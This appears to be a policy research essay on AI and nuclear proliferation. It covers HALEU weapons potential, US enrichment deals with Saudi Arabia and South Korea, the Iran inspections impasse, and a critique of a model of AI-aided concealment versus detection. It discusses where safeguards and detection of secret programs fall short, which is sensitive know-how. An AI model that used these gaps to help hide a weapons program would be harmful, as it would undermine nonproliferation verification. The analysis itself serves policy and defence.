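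A newcomer would find it hard to compete with these companies. According to figures cited by GAO, the 96 large American reactors need about 15 million SWU a year, or roughly 156,000 each. A country with two such reactors would need about 2 percent of that total. To enrich its own fuel, it would have to build a small, expensive plant instead of buying enrichment from a large one. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, points out that states without nuclear weapons can and do buy fuel without enriching any themselves. South Korea has a better commercial case because it has more than two dozen reactors.

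*More than We Need* (Macdonald), an earlier study of projected world capacity, found that there was too much enrichment capacity and that the surplus would last. The study predates the United States' 2024 ban on imports of Russian enriched uranium. A surplus in Russia doesn't help a country that won't buy from Russia or fears that Russia won't sell to it. GAO reports that the United States imported 81 percent of its enrichment in 2024, with Russia supplying about a fifth of total US demand, and describes dependence on foreign suppliers as a risk. American diplomats who tell other governments to rely on imports therefore have to explain why their own government is spending billions to avoid doing so.

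The best example of fuel demand spreading enrichment is an enrichment agreement between TerraPower, an American reactor developer, and a company in South Africa. TerraPower told GAO that it made the agreement because it doubted that the Department of Energy could supply enough fuel in time for its first reactor. The agreement gives South Africa a commercial reason to enrich uranium, but it may not lead to a working plant, and South Africa, which once made its own bombs, already has the relevant expertise.

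### The dispute over HALEU

TerraPower needs high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235. Many new reactor designs use it because more concentrated fuel lets a reactor be smaller or run longer between refuellings. Governments treat 20 percent as the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, so material just below it gets lighter protection than material just above.

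*The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, published in the journal Science in 2024 by Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman and three other specialists, argued that HALEU near the top of its range could be used in a weapon without further enrichment. It argued that the old enrichment limit had seemed safe partly because research reactors used so little of the material, whereas commercial reactors would use far more. If HALEU fuel became common, countries could obtain it openly and "would be only days away from a bomb", according to a press release from the Union of Concerned Scientists, where Lyman works. The paper recommended that Congress have the National Nuclear Security Administration commission a new review of the risks.

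But every known nuclear arsenal relies on highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so no country is known to have considered HALEU a good enough substitute. A state that wants a missile warhead would have strong reasons to prefer better material. Civil HALEU would also be under safeguards in any non-nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the NPT, and a state that seized its fuel would be taking a visible and probably irreversible step for a poor weapon.

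These replies cast more doubt on whether a state would choose HALEU for a bomb than on whether it could use it. A government in a desperate war, or a terrorist group, might accept a poor weapon. The safeguards reply is also weaker than it looks, because inspectors who discover a diversion need time to raise the alarm and other governments need time to act. Kemp and colleagues argue that they would not have that time.

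The dispute matters mainly for countries that import fuel and have no centrifuges. If Kemp and colleagues are right, an imported reactor could bring such a country much closer to a bomb, and the usual reassurance about imported fuel would not hold for this kind of reactor. A country with centrifuges could use a stock of HALEU to reach weapons-grade uranium sooner even if HALEU can't be used directly in a bomb, since most of the enrichment would already be done. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because the most relevant calculations are secret.

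There is still time to settle it, because so little HALEU exists. GAO cites a 2021 industry forecast that reactor developers would need a total of 700 tonnes by 2030. The Department of Energy now expects to make 23.4 tonnes available by then, about 3 percent of that. The department has estimated that American companies will need 50 tonnes a year by 2035 and 500 by 2050, but some people GAO interviewed doubted the higher forecasts. Only Russia and China can currently produce HALEU at scale. Urenco expects to make 10 tonnes a year in Britain from the early 2030s.

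AI's electricity demand probably affects proliferation most by increasing demand for HALEU. Technology companies have invested in the kind of reactor developer that is asking for this fuel, and more than 15 advanced designs were at some stage of American licensing in February 2026. Reviewing the fuel would cost very little compared with redesigning those reactors after customers had bought them.

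### American enrichment policy in 2026

For decades the United States tried to keep enrichment from spreading, even to friendly countries. Under its model agreement, signed in 2009, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised not to enrich or reprocess and accepted the Additional Protocol. War on the Rocks reports that few other countries would accept this "gold standard", while Russia and China won reactor contracts without demanding it.

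The Trump administration has moved further from that model. In *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, Mintz and Sharp (2026) see a contradiction between the administration's demand for zero enrichment in Iran, backed by military force, and its tolerance of enrichment elsewhere. A May 2025 executive order calls for at least 19 new nuclear cooperation agreements by the end of 2028, on top of the 26 in force. Mintz and Sharp fear that negotiators in a hurry will make concessions on enrichment. They propose that Washington keep exporting reactors but combine the exports with fuel-sharing arrangements and tougher safeguards, so that customers get nuclear energy without enrichment technology.

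#### Saudi Arabia

In July 2026, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement that requires a two-year study of whether enriching uranium in the kingdom would be commercially viable. FDD reports that this study could lead to enrichment up to 5 percent, and that a separate study would consider HALEU. If the two-year study finds enrichment viable, an American company might build and run the plant without giving Saudi staff access to the technology. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, doubts that Washington could prevent leaks or protect such a plant in a war. If the study finds enrichment isn't viable, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to enrich by itself or with another partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Davenport cites.

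So either result of the study could end in Saudi enrichment. A negative result would usefully delay it by ten years, but would also remove the American operator. Two side letters to the agreement remain classified. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) suggests they probably contain more of the terms on enrichment, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strict the limits are.

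The day after the signing, Trump said the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The deal's text contains no such condition. The administration sent the deal to Congress in August. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, predicted that it would come into force later that month. The Democrats won both houses in November, so the next Congress could still obstruct the work.

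Saudi Arabia has no power reactor yet, so fuel demand doesn't explain very well why it wants to enrich uranium. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has given a more obvious reason by saying that the country would build nuclear weapons if Iran did. The administration says it wants to keep Saudi Arabia from buying Russian or Chinese reactors. FDD replies that there is no public evidence that either country offered the Saudis enrichment. It also criticises the official risk assessment for leaving out whether Turkey, Egypt or the UAE would now want enrichment too. That is a serious omission, because the UAE's agreement lets it ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour better ones.

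#### South Korea

South Korea failed to win advance American consent for enrichment and reprocessing when it negotiated its current nuclear agreement with the United States, which dates from 2015. In late 2025 the White House said it now supported a process leading to both. That support was part of a larger deal that included $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States, lower tariffs and help with nuclear-powered submarines.

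Little has happened since. Ji (2026), in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, reported in November that the security talks had effectively stalled after one meeting in early June because the investments were late. A country's access to enrichment thus came to depend partly on how quickly its companies spent money in America, which has little to do with a shortage of reactor fuel.

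The Saudi deal has given South Korea a new argument for enrichment. Four days after the signing, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) cited the deal in demanding equal treatment. *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Enrichment* (Kim, 2026) describes how closely Seoul has followed the agreement. South Korea can fairly point to its large reactor fleet and the Additional Protocol it has in force. But it tried to build a bomb in the 1970s, and in January 2023 then-President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that it could build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. Polls regularly find that most South Koreans want their country to have them. Each exception makes the next refusal harder to defend, so precedent may spread enrichment faster than demand for fuel does.

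#### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April, and a memorandum signed in June gave the two governments 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear program and on sanctions. They missed the deadline of 17 August, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

The American demand may since have softened. In October Vice President Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity, which some experts took as a retreat from demanding zero enrichment, according to *US sets new demands for Iran deal* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. Iran hasn't conceded much in return. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that he repeated this position in November. On 6 December Iranian media quoted the foreign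 minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying that Iran was ready to negotiate if the United States was sincere, and equally ready for another war.

The three cases affect each other. If Saudi Arabia may enrich to 5 percent, Iran will find it easier to reject zero enrichment as unfair, and if Iran keeps some enrichment, Saudi Arabia will have less reason to give up its own. More plants would also mean more work for the IAEA, whose head of safeguards calls current conditions more "financially strained than ever before" (Madden 2026, *Viewpoint*).

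### Does latency lead to weapons?

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that people overstate the link between nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. Historically, states with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire the weapons. Miller accepts that energy programs give a state more technical ability, but thinks they also create political obstacles. A civil program attracts attention, so other governments are more likely to notice a weapons program and put pressure on the state. A state that depends on foreign suppliers for its electricity also has more to lose from sanctions.

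This is good evidence that the spread of power reactors should not cause much alarm. It is weaker evidence about enrichment plants, because one of Miller's two mechanisms depends on foreign supply, and a country that makes its own fuel can keep its reactors running longer under sanctions. Much of the record also comes from decades when the United States worked to keep enrichment and reprocessing from spreading, so it may partly reflect the success of that policy. Suppliers may also have refused to sell reactors to the most worrying countries, which would make energy programs look safer than they are.

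Fuhrmann found that about half of the countries able to make enough material for a bomb went on to arm. That count is a better guide to enrichment and reprocessing. But it doesn't mean that a new enrichment plant gives its owner a 50 percent chance of getting the bomb, because several of the countries that armed had built their plants in order to make weapons.

Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) gives a reason to care about latency even if it never leads to a bomb. A latent state can deter an enemy or press an ally by hinting that it might arm, which gives it some of the political benefits of nuclear weapons without the expense or a breach of the NPT. These benefits could make proliferation less likely, since a government that gets what it wants by hinting has less need of the weapon. They also explain why a government might want an enrichment plant that loses money. The Saudi crown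 prince's threat to match Iran would be much more credible if the kingdom could enrich uranium.

Iran's experience suggests that such influence has limits. In June 2025 Iran was about as close to a bomb as a state can easily get without building one, and that helped bring on an attack. A country with powerful friends, such as South Korea, would be less likely to be bombed, but its neighbours might respond by building plants of their own.

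Suppose, for illustration, that 20 countries build their first reactors over the next few decades, AI's electricity demand prompts a tenth of them to do so, one newcomer in ten goes on to enrich uranium, and half of those build nuclear weapons. AI's electricity demand would then add 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1 nuclear-armed states. If, for diplomatic reasons, the United States instead lets two countries enrich, and half of those build weapons, that adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 nuclear-armed state, ten times as many. Half is probably too high in both cases, for the reason just given, but lowering it equally in both doesn't change the ratio.

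### Multinational plants and fuel guarantees

If countries enrich uranium because they fear losing their supply, other governments could remove that fear by guaranteeing their fuel. Third Way, an American think tank, calls confidence in reliable fuel supply a linchpin of efforts to stop the spread of weapons-usable material. Since 2019, the IAEA has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that member states can buy from if politics interrupts their normal supply. The reserve holds roughly enough for one large reactor, so it could cover an emergency but not a long embargo against several countries.

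A multinational plant goes further by giving customers a share in the business. The governments involved can watch each other, and none can easily take over the plant for a weapons program without the rest knowing. The record is mixed. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German venture since the 1970s, has supplied reactors reliably, but A.Q. Khan stole the centrifuge plans from it. Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment venture, under the Shah. It didn't get the fuel it expected after the 1979 revolution, and its officials have since cited this as proof that foreign promises are worthless.

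The risk from a shared plant depends on where it is as well as who owns it. A plant in an existing supplier state brings no other state closer to a bomb, while one on Saudi soil would leave equipment that the host might later seize. Seizing it would be a drastic step, and foreign operators could refuse to run the equipment or disable it before leaving. Even so, the host would have a large head start over a country that has only imported fuel.

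An offer of cheap, guaranteed fuel doesn't help much if a government's real motive is status or deterrence. But the offer is still useful, because refusing it makes the government's other motives easier to see.

### Is this AI uplift?

If building reactors for data centres brings a country closer to a bomb, that isn't AI uplift, because uplift comes from using AI and the country may never have asked a model about uranium. The effect would be the same if the electricity went to aluminium smelters, so it isn't evidence of whether developers have ranked their models' abilities correctly. Someone who counts every consequence of the AI industry as AI risk can include it, but should then count only the share of new reactors that is due to AI.

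But AI helps a state more if it is already close to a bomb. AI can do little for a state that cannot produce fissile material, even if it helps with calculations or project management. Once a state has a large enrichment plant, as Iran did, work on the weapon itself becomes the slowest step, and any months that AI saves on that work bring the first weapon closer. A government that lets enrichment spread therefore also makes AI more useful to any new plant owner that decides to build a bomb.

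## Could AI make a secret weapons program harder to find?

AI would make a secret weapons program harder to find if it improved concealment faster than detection, but nobody has measured either rate. The main formal argument for concern is a model by Allison and Herzog, in which concealment overtakes detection within seven years even if AI advances slowly, though that result comes largely from the curves they chose. In Iran, inspectors have already lost track of a large stock of enriched uranium because of war and refused access, rather than AI.

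### How the model works

Allison and Herzog sort technologies into two groups. The first helps a state work towards a bomb unnoticed and includes AI, 3D printing and simulation software. The second helps outsiders detect that work and includes satellites, sensors and software that searches trade records. They score each group, using P(t) for concealment and D(t) for detection, where t is the number of years since 2025. The Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is P(t) − D(t), so a negative value means detection leads.

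Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, so the index starts at −30. The scores have no unit. Allison and Herzog picked them to match the common view that detection now has a comfortable lead. Concealment then follows an S-shaped curve that climbs quickly and levels off at 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g depends on the scenario. At 0.23 ("Limited AI"), concealment would double every three years if nothing held it back, about as fast as 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery have spread. At 0.33 ("Disruptive AI"), it would double every 25 months, the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. At 1.19 ("Transformative AI"), it would double every seven months, as some AI abilities were doing in 2025.

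Detection rises in steps, to 55 in year 3 and 59 in year 7, because governments have tended to improve it only after a shock. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret program led to the Additional Protocol.

Equation 5 in the paper turns the index into the chance that somebody discovers a secret program:

Pr(D) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.10 is a floor, so even the best-hidden program has a 10 percent chance of discovery. The chance falls sharply as concealment overtakes detection. It is 98 percent when concealment is ten points behind, 55 percent when the two are level, and 12 percent when concealment is ten points ahead.

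Equation 7 adds up the attempts that escape discovery over T years:

R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(RAI(t)) × [1 − Pr(D_t)] dt

Here λ is the number of secret attempts that states begin per year, and the bracket is the share of them that nobody finds.

### Working through the numbers

In the simpler version of the model, λ is always 0.05, or one attempt every 20 years. Allison and Herzog reach this figure by assuming that each of about ten technically advanced states has a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting a secret program.

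The results are easy to approximate by hand once we know when the curves cross, because the formula behaves like a switch. When concealment is well ahead, 90 percent of attempts escape detection, so each year adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts. Years in which detection leads add almost nothing.

In the slow case, concealment overtakes detection while detection is at 55. Setting P(t) equal to 55 gives e^(−0.23t) = 0.236, so t is about 6.3 years. Detection rises to 59 in year 7, but concealment has just reached 60 by then, so it leads for 3.7 of the ten years. Multiplying 3.7 by 0.045 gives 0.17. The other two cases are calculated the same way.

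| Scenario | Growth rate g | Concealment takes the lead | Years of lead in ten | Years × 0.045 | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.23 | Year 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.33 | Year 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Transformative AI | 1.19 | Year 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The published results are expected numbers of undetected attempts in ten years. If the expected number is R, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R), which comes to 16, 23 and 33 percent.

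Growth is about five times as rapid in the fast case as in the slow case, but the result is only 2.4 times as high. With a constant attempt rate, the result could never exceed 0.45, because concealment can be ahead of detection for at most ten years.

#### When states respond to the odds

The most alarming figure comes from a second version, in which states try more often when they expect to avoid detection. It uses the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between states that hedge (build civil capability and put off the decision), hide (pursue a weapon in secret) and sprint (race for one openly). Allison and Herzog expect more hiding as the risk of discovery falls, so they let the attempt rate rise to as much as four times its normal level. Most of the increase comes when concealment leads by around 40 points.

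In the slow case this doesn't change the published result, because concealment never gets that far ahead within ten years. In the fast case the expected number of undetected attempts rises from 0.40 to 1.44, and the chance of at least one rises to 76 percent. (Equation 7 with the printed settings gives a slightly lower number of attempts, about 1.34.) So most of the estimated danger in the worst scenario comes from an assumption about how rulers behave. Allison and Herzog say they based these settings on "plausibility rather than precedent".

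Governments might respond more slowly than this, because they would have trouble noticing that the odds of hiding a program had improved. A government that hides one successfully won't announce it, so others hear mainly about the failures.

### Two mistakes in the paper

Equation 2, an earlier formula for the chance of discovery, has the wrong sign, so better concealment makes discovery more likely. The published results match equation 5, which has the correct sign, so the error doesn't affect them. But anyone who rebuilt the model from equation 2 would wrongly find that slow AI is the most dangerous, with about 0.31 undetected attempts in ten years, compared with about 0.05 for fast AI. One appendix repeats the wrong sign, and another uses the right one.

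The more important mistake concerns a "moonshot" program that Allison and Herzog test. It consists of three large upgrades, in years 1, 3 and 6, which would raise detection to 82 and make detectors more discriminating. In the slow case, this cuts the expected number of undetected attempts from 0.17 to 0.003, a reduction of 98 percent. According to the paper, the detection and concealment curves then never cross. But concealment is still climbing towards 120, and it passes 82 in year 10.3, about four months after the count of attempts stops.

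If the count ran for 20 years with no further upgrades, there would be about 0.62 undetected attempts with ordinary detectors and 0.43 with the better ones, so the benefit would shrink from 98 percent to about 30 percent.

The better detectors are therefore easier to judge by the delay they buy.

| Scenario | Lead begins, ordinary detectors | Lead begins, better detectors | Delay | Undetected attempts in ten years |
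|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | Year 6.3 | Year 10.3 | 4 years | 0.17 falls to 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | Year 4.4 | Year 7.2 | 2.8 years | 0.26 falls to 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | Year 1.1 | Year 1.4 | 4 months | 0.40 falls to 0.39 |

A four-year delay would give governments time to work on the next upgrade, but a four-month delay would be too short to be useful, which supports Allison and Herzog's main policy conclusion. If concealment really did improve as fast as AI did in 2025, better detectors on this schedule would hardly help, and governments would have to restrict the technology or give states less reason to want a bomb.

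Even then, better detectors could discourage some attempts. In the fast case with opportunistic states, they cut the expected number of attempts from 1.44 to 0.90. They limit concealment's eventual lead to 38 points instead of 61, so fewer states are tempted to try, though they don't find many more programs.

### How much depends on the assumed curves

Concealment can rise to 120, while detection never exceeds 59 with ordinary upgrades or 82 with the moonshot. Concealment therefore ends up ahead in every scenario, and the speed of AI affects only when that happens. Allison and Herzog describe the ceiling on concealment as a stylised stand-in for physical limits, such as how much material a program can process. They tried ceilings from 100 to 140, all above 82. If physical limits stopped concealment at 75, the moonshot detectors would stay ahead permanently once the last upgrade arrived in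 year 6, although with very fast AI, concealment would lead for about three years before then.

The choice of that ceiling reflects much of the wider dispute about AI and nuclear weapons. People who think the material is the real obstacle would set it low, because a program still needs uranium, a plant and staff however good its software is. People who expect AI to shrink the plant and the staff would set it high. The model can show what follows from either belief, but not which belief is right.

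The result depends just as much on the shape of the detection curve. Suppose detection also followed an S-shaped curve, starting from 50 with a ceiling of 120. If it grew at the same rate as concealment, concealment would never catch up. If concealment grew at 0.33 and detection at 0.23, concealment would take 12.7 years to catch up, which is longer than the period Allison and Herzog studied. But if concealment grew at 1.19 and detection at half that rate, it would take only 2.1 years. So under a fairly generous assumption about detection, there is still reason to worry about very fast AI, but not about slow or medium AI.

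There is some reason to think detection could keep up with concealment. Although governments are slow to buy inspection equipment, analysts can use commercial daily satellite images and the same general-purpose AI as a proliferator.

The growth rates also come from measurements of other things. The fast one describes how quickly AI models improved at certain tasks, and an AI model that can handle a task twice as long doesn't make a centrifuge plant half as visible. Montgomery's objection that weak states struggle to absorb new technology applies here too. Allison and Herzog published their model on 26 September 2025, according to the Belfer Center's record. Counting from that date, concealment in the fast case would already have overtaken detection in October 2026, and by early December a new secret program would have had only about a one in four chance of discovery. AI has advanced very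 quickly since the paper came out, but there is no public evidence that the chance of finding a secret program has collapsed. Such evidence would be hard to find, since the missed programs would be secret.

#### Is detection really that good today?

With the index at −30, equation 5 gives about a five in a million chance of missing a secret program. Allison and Herzog say they set the steepness of the curve to match an IAEA planning standard of about 90 percent detection, but in their formula that figure applies only when concealment is about five points behind. The standard is also for detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. Inspectors know what should be at a declared site and can count it, but 90 percent may be too optimistic for finding a plant that nobody has declared.

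In the model, a program that begins when detection is strong is therefore almost certain to fail, and all the danger comes later. If today's detection is much worse than the model assumes, some of the danger already exists and AI is responsible for less of it.

The model also counts each attempt only once, using the odds of discovery when the attempt begins. Real programs last for years, and a defector, a suspicious shipment or a revealing photograph could expose them in any year. The successful programs that began after 1970 took 17 years on average. If the 10 percent floor applied separately in each year, only about 17 percent of 17-year programs would stay hidden to the end. AI could therefore help a program stay hidden by making it much faster, even if it didn't make the program harder to detect in any given year.

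An undetected attempt isn't the same as a new nuclear state, either, because bad management can ruin a program that nobody has found.

#### The paper's own caveats

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking about policy and say it isn't a forecast. They treat attempts as independent events, although one state's program can frighten a neighbour into starting its own. They also leave out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics. Readers who disagree with their settings can change them in a browser tool the two published.

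Varying the main settings one at a time did not change the ranking of the three scenarios. Raising the size of the opportunism effect from 1 to 5 (the normal setting is 3) more than doubled the risk. Raising the ceiling to 140 increased the risk in the fast case by about 15 percent. Small changes to the steepness of the detection curve had little effect.

The claims about the floor are less consistent. The paper reports in one place that raising the floor from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk if AI advances explosively. That contradicts Equation 5, under which the share of programs that escape would fall only from 90 to 85 percent. A result in an appendix is more believable, with the risk rising by about a quarter when the floor drops from 25 to 5 percent. Allison and Herzog recommend wider environmental sampling to raise the floor. This may still be worth paying for, but their model supports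 it less than they suggest. The model gives much better support for their other main recommendation, reducing the motives for starting a program through measures such as security guarantees.

### How secret programs have come to light

Allison and Herzog list four secret nuclear efforts that went beyond basic research and that outsiders have uncovered since 1991.

| Program | What outsiders found | What happened |
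|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A large enrichment effort that inspectors had mostly missed | It came to light in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War |
| Iran | Undeclared enrichment and heavy-water sites | They became public in 2002, and the IAEA began a long investigation |
| Syria | The al-Kibar reactor | Israel bombed it in 2007 |
| North Korea | A program restarted after the 1994–2002 freeze | North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons |

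They use this list to check their assumed attempt rate of 0.05 a year. Four programs in 34 years would be about 0.12 a year, but the programs in Iraq and North Korea began before 1991. Without them, the rate is 0.06, close to the assumed rate. Iran's program also predates 1991, since Iran had become A.Q. Khan's customer by 1987. Leaving it out would halve the rate again, to 0.03. The list also omits Libya and can't include undiscovered programs. The true rate could easily be half or twice what the paper assumes, and in the simpler version of the model the results would change in proportion.

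Routine inspections of declared sites were poor at finding secret programs in these cases. Iraq ran a large secret program while inspectors were in the country checking other sites. North Korea's activities in the early 1990s showed how hard it is to check whether a state has declared everything. War, intelligence work and leaks did more to expose them. Better software for checking declared material wouldn't have made much difference, but software that helped analysts decide where else to look might have.

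Discovery has also been slow. Fifteen years passed between Iran's first dealings with Khan and the public exposure of its sites, although some intelligence agencies may have known earlier. The IAEA then investigated from 2002 to 2015 and opened another major investigation in 2019, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). The 2019 investigation concerned four places where Iran had done nuclear work or kept material without declaring it. The agency found clear evidence of past violations but none of a current secret program, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

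North Korea built nuclear weapons even though other governments knew about its program. Detection only gives other governments a chance to stop a program, so a model of how well states can hide one leaves out whether those governments would succeed.

### What AI adds to satellites and inspections

AI can already help find secret weapons programs by searching satellite images for changes faster than people can. New thermal satellites can detect heat from reactors and some enrichment plants. Allison and Herzog report that combining thermal images with AI shows early promise, but say that automatic detection remains difficult because states disguise nuclear sites.

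AI has most clearly succeeded at recognising nuclear tests. The organisation that monitors the treaty banning them uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining readings from the ground, the air and the sea with measurements of radioactive particles. The task suits AI because there are many earthquakes to learn from and a test produces signals that are hard to suppress. But a test comes at the end of a weapons program, and a state can build a weapon without testing it.

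Secret enrichment plants are much harder for AI to find, partly because there are so few known examples. Suppose software checks 50,000 industrial buildings in a country, one of which hides a plant. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the ordinary buildings, analysts will have about 500 false leads to rule out. They could discard many of these using other information, such as the trade records that NTI and C4ADS have searched with machine learning, but somebody may have to visit the remaining sites.

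Inspectors don't have much time to spare for that. In 2024 they made just over two verification visits per facility, according to IAEA figures (2025). The agency is also developing AI tools for safeguards. According to Allison and Herzog, these include tools that flag unusual events in surveillance footage and "digital twins", computer models of a facility that analysts can compare with its real readings. Such tools could save many hours of watching uneventful footage. But they work best at sites that already have cameras and records, so they would mostly help inspectors catch misuse of a declared plant.

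AI might also help design plants that are easier to monitor. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, an American webinar planned for October 2026, was to cover using digital twins to compare reactor designs and make monitoring easier from the start. Adding a camera mount to a drawing would be cheaper than adding one to a finished building. The agenda also included the risks of relying on AI in such sensitive work.

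How much of this reaches inspectors could depend on funding, since the agency's finances are already strained. Allison and Herzog say detector development is underfunded and propose a joint program of governments, inspection bodies and technology companies that would offer prizes for new tools and put them into use quickly. In their model, when concealment is improving rapidly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size does. This is one of their more practical findings, since it favours buying adequate tools now over waiting for excellent ones.

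#### The right to go and look

Even if software correctly identifies a suspicious warehouse, an inspector's legal right to visit it depends mainly on whether the country has an Additional Protocol. By the IAEA's count, about a quarter of the states with safeguards agreements don't have one. More states are joining, but not necessarily those that matter most. In a June 2026 statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU welcomed new protocols in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia, none of which has a nuclear industry.

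Inspections have wider gaps in some states. For 2024, the IAEA could not reach a safeguards conclusion for 15 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. All 15 still had an old version of the small quantities protocol, which exempts states with little or no nuclear material from most inspection duties. These states are unlikely to be building bombs, but the exemption makes sense only while they have little nuclear activity. AI analysis of satellite images could at least draw attention to new construction in one of them.

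A single global score for detection hides these differences. A secret plant in Japan, which has an Additional Protocol and a large declared industry that inspectors know well, would have different odds of being found than one in a country that refuses short-notice visits. AI may help detection most where inspectors have the right to follow up a lead but don't know where to start.

### What inspectors can see in Iran

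In Iran, inspectors know where they want to look and can't get in. They withdrew after the June 2025 strikes, but by November 2025 they had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The new war that began in February 2026 interrupted this work. In the third quarter of 2026, they inspected only the Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

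The agency's knowledge of the rest is out of date. The table combines the IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), with news reports from November.

| Subject | What the agency last knew | What it can establish now |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | An estimated 9,875 kg in June 2025, including 441 kg enriched to 60 percent | Neither the amount nor the location |
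| Centrifuges | It last had access to the workshops in February 2021 | Neither the number nor whether Iran is making more |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 | Neither its exact location nor whether it holds nuclear material |
| Bushehr power plant | Inspectors visited in June and September 2026 | They can still check it |

Iran told the IAEA that it had an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that the plant's location remains unknown. Diplomats think it is in a tunnel network. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

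Satellite images have helped the IAEA monitor Iran's nuclear sites, but they have not replaced inspections. From commercial images, the agency identified damaged entrance buildings at Natanz in March 2026 and severe damage at a heavy-water plant later that month. In February it had noticed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused the same day. The agency also saw activity at the bombed enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow. WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment* quotes the agency as saying that without access it could not confirm "the nature and the purpose of the activities".

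Better image analysis could help analysts count the vehicles at Isfahan and spot any that returned, but it couldn't reliably show whether they carried uranium or repair crews. Inspectors also need "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of the material kept through counts, seals and cameras. Once the record breaks, they have to find and measure the material again. Some of it may be under rubble, which would make it hard to tell a buried container from a missing one.

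In Iran, detection fell sharply within days, even though outsiders were watching the country more closely than almost any other. This doesn't fit Allison and Herzog's model well, because detection either improves or stays the same in every scenario they consider. A government worried about secret programs therefore has to plan for sudden losses of access as well as gradual progress in concealment.

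The response to the loss was slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but put off reporting it to the UN Security Council. According to a UK government statement (2026), the board deferred the step again that September and in March 2026, each time giving Iran more room to change course. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* that the board made the referral in September 2026, the first in 20 years. There were reasons for patience, including the negotiations and the bombing, but a state with material close to weapons grade could do a great deal in the 15 months between the finding and the referral.

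At the end of November, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, was still rejecting the demands for inspections and wanted the agency to condemn the strikes, according to ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026). Iran denies seeking a bomb. If it decided to build one in secret, it would start with a stock of uranium that the agency can't locate and perhaps an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. AI might help it work faster or with fewer people, but these existing advantages would do far more to keep the program hidden.
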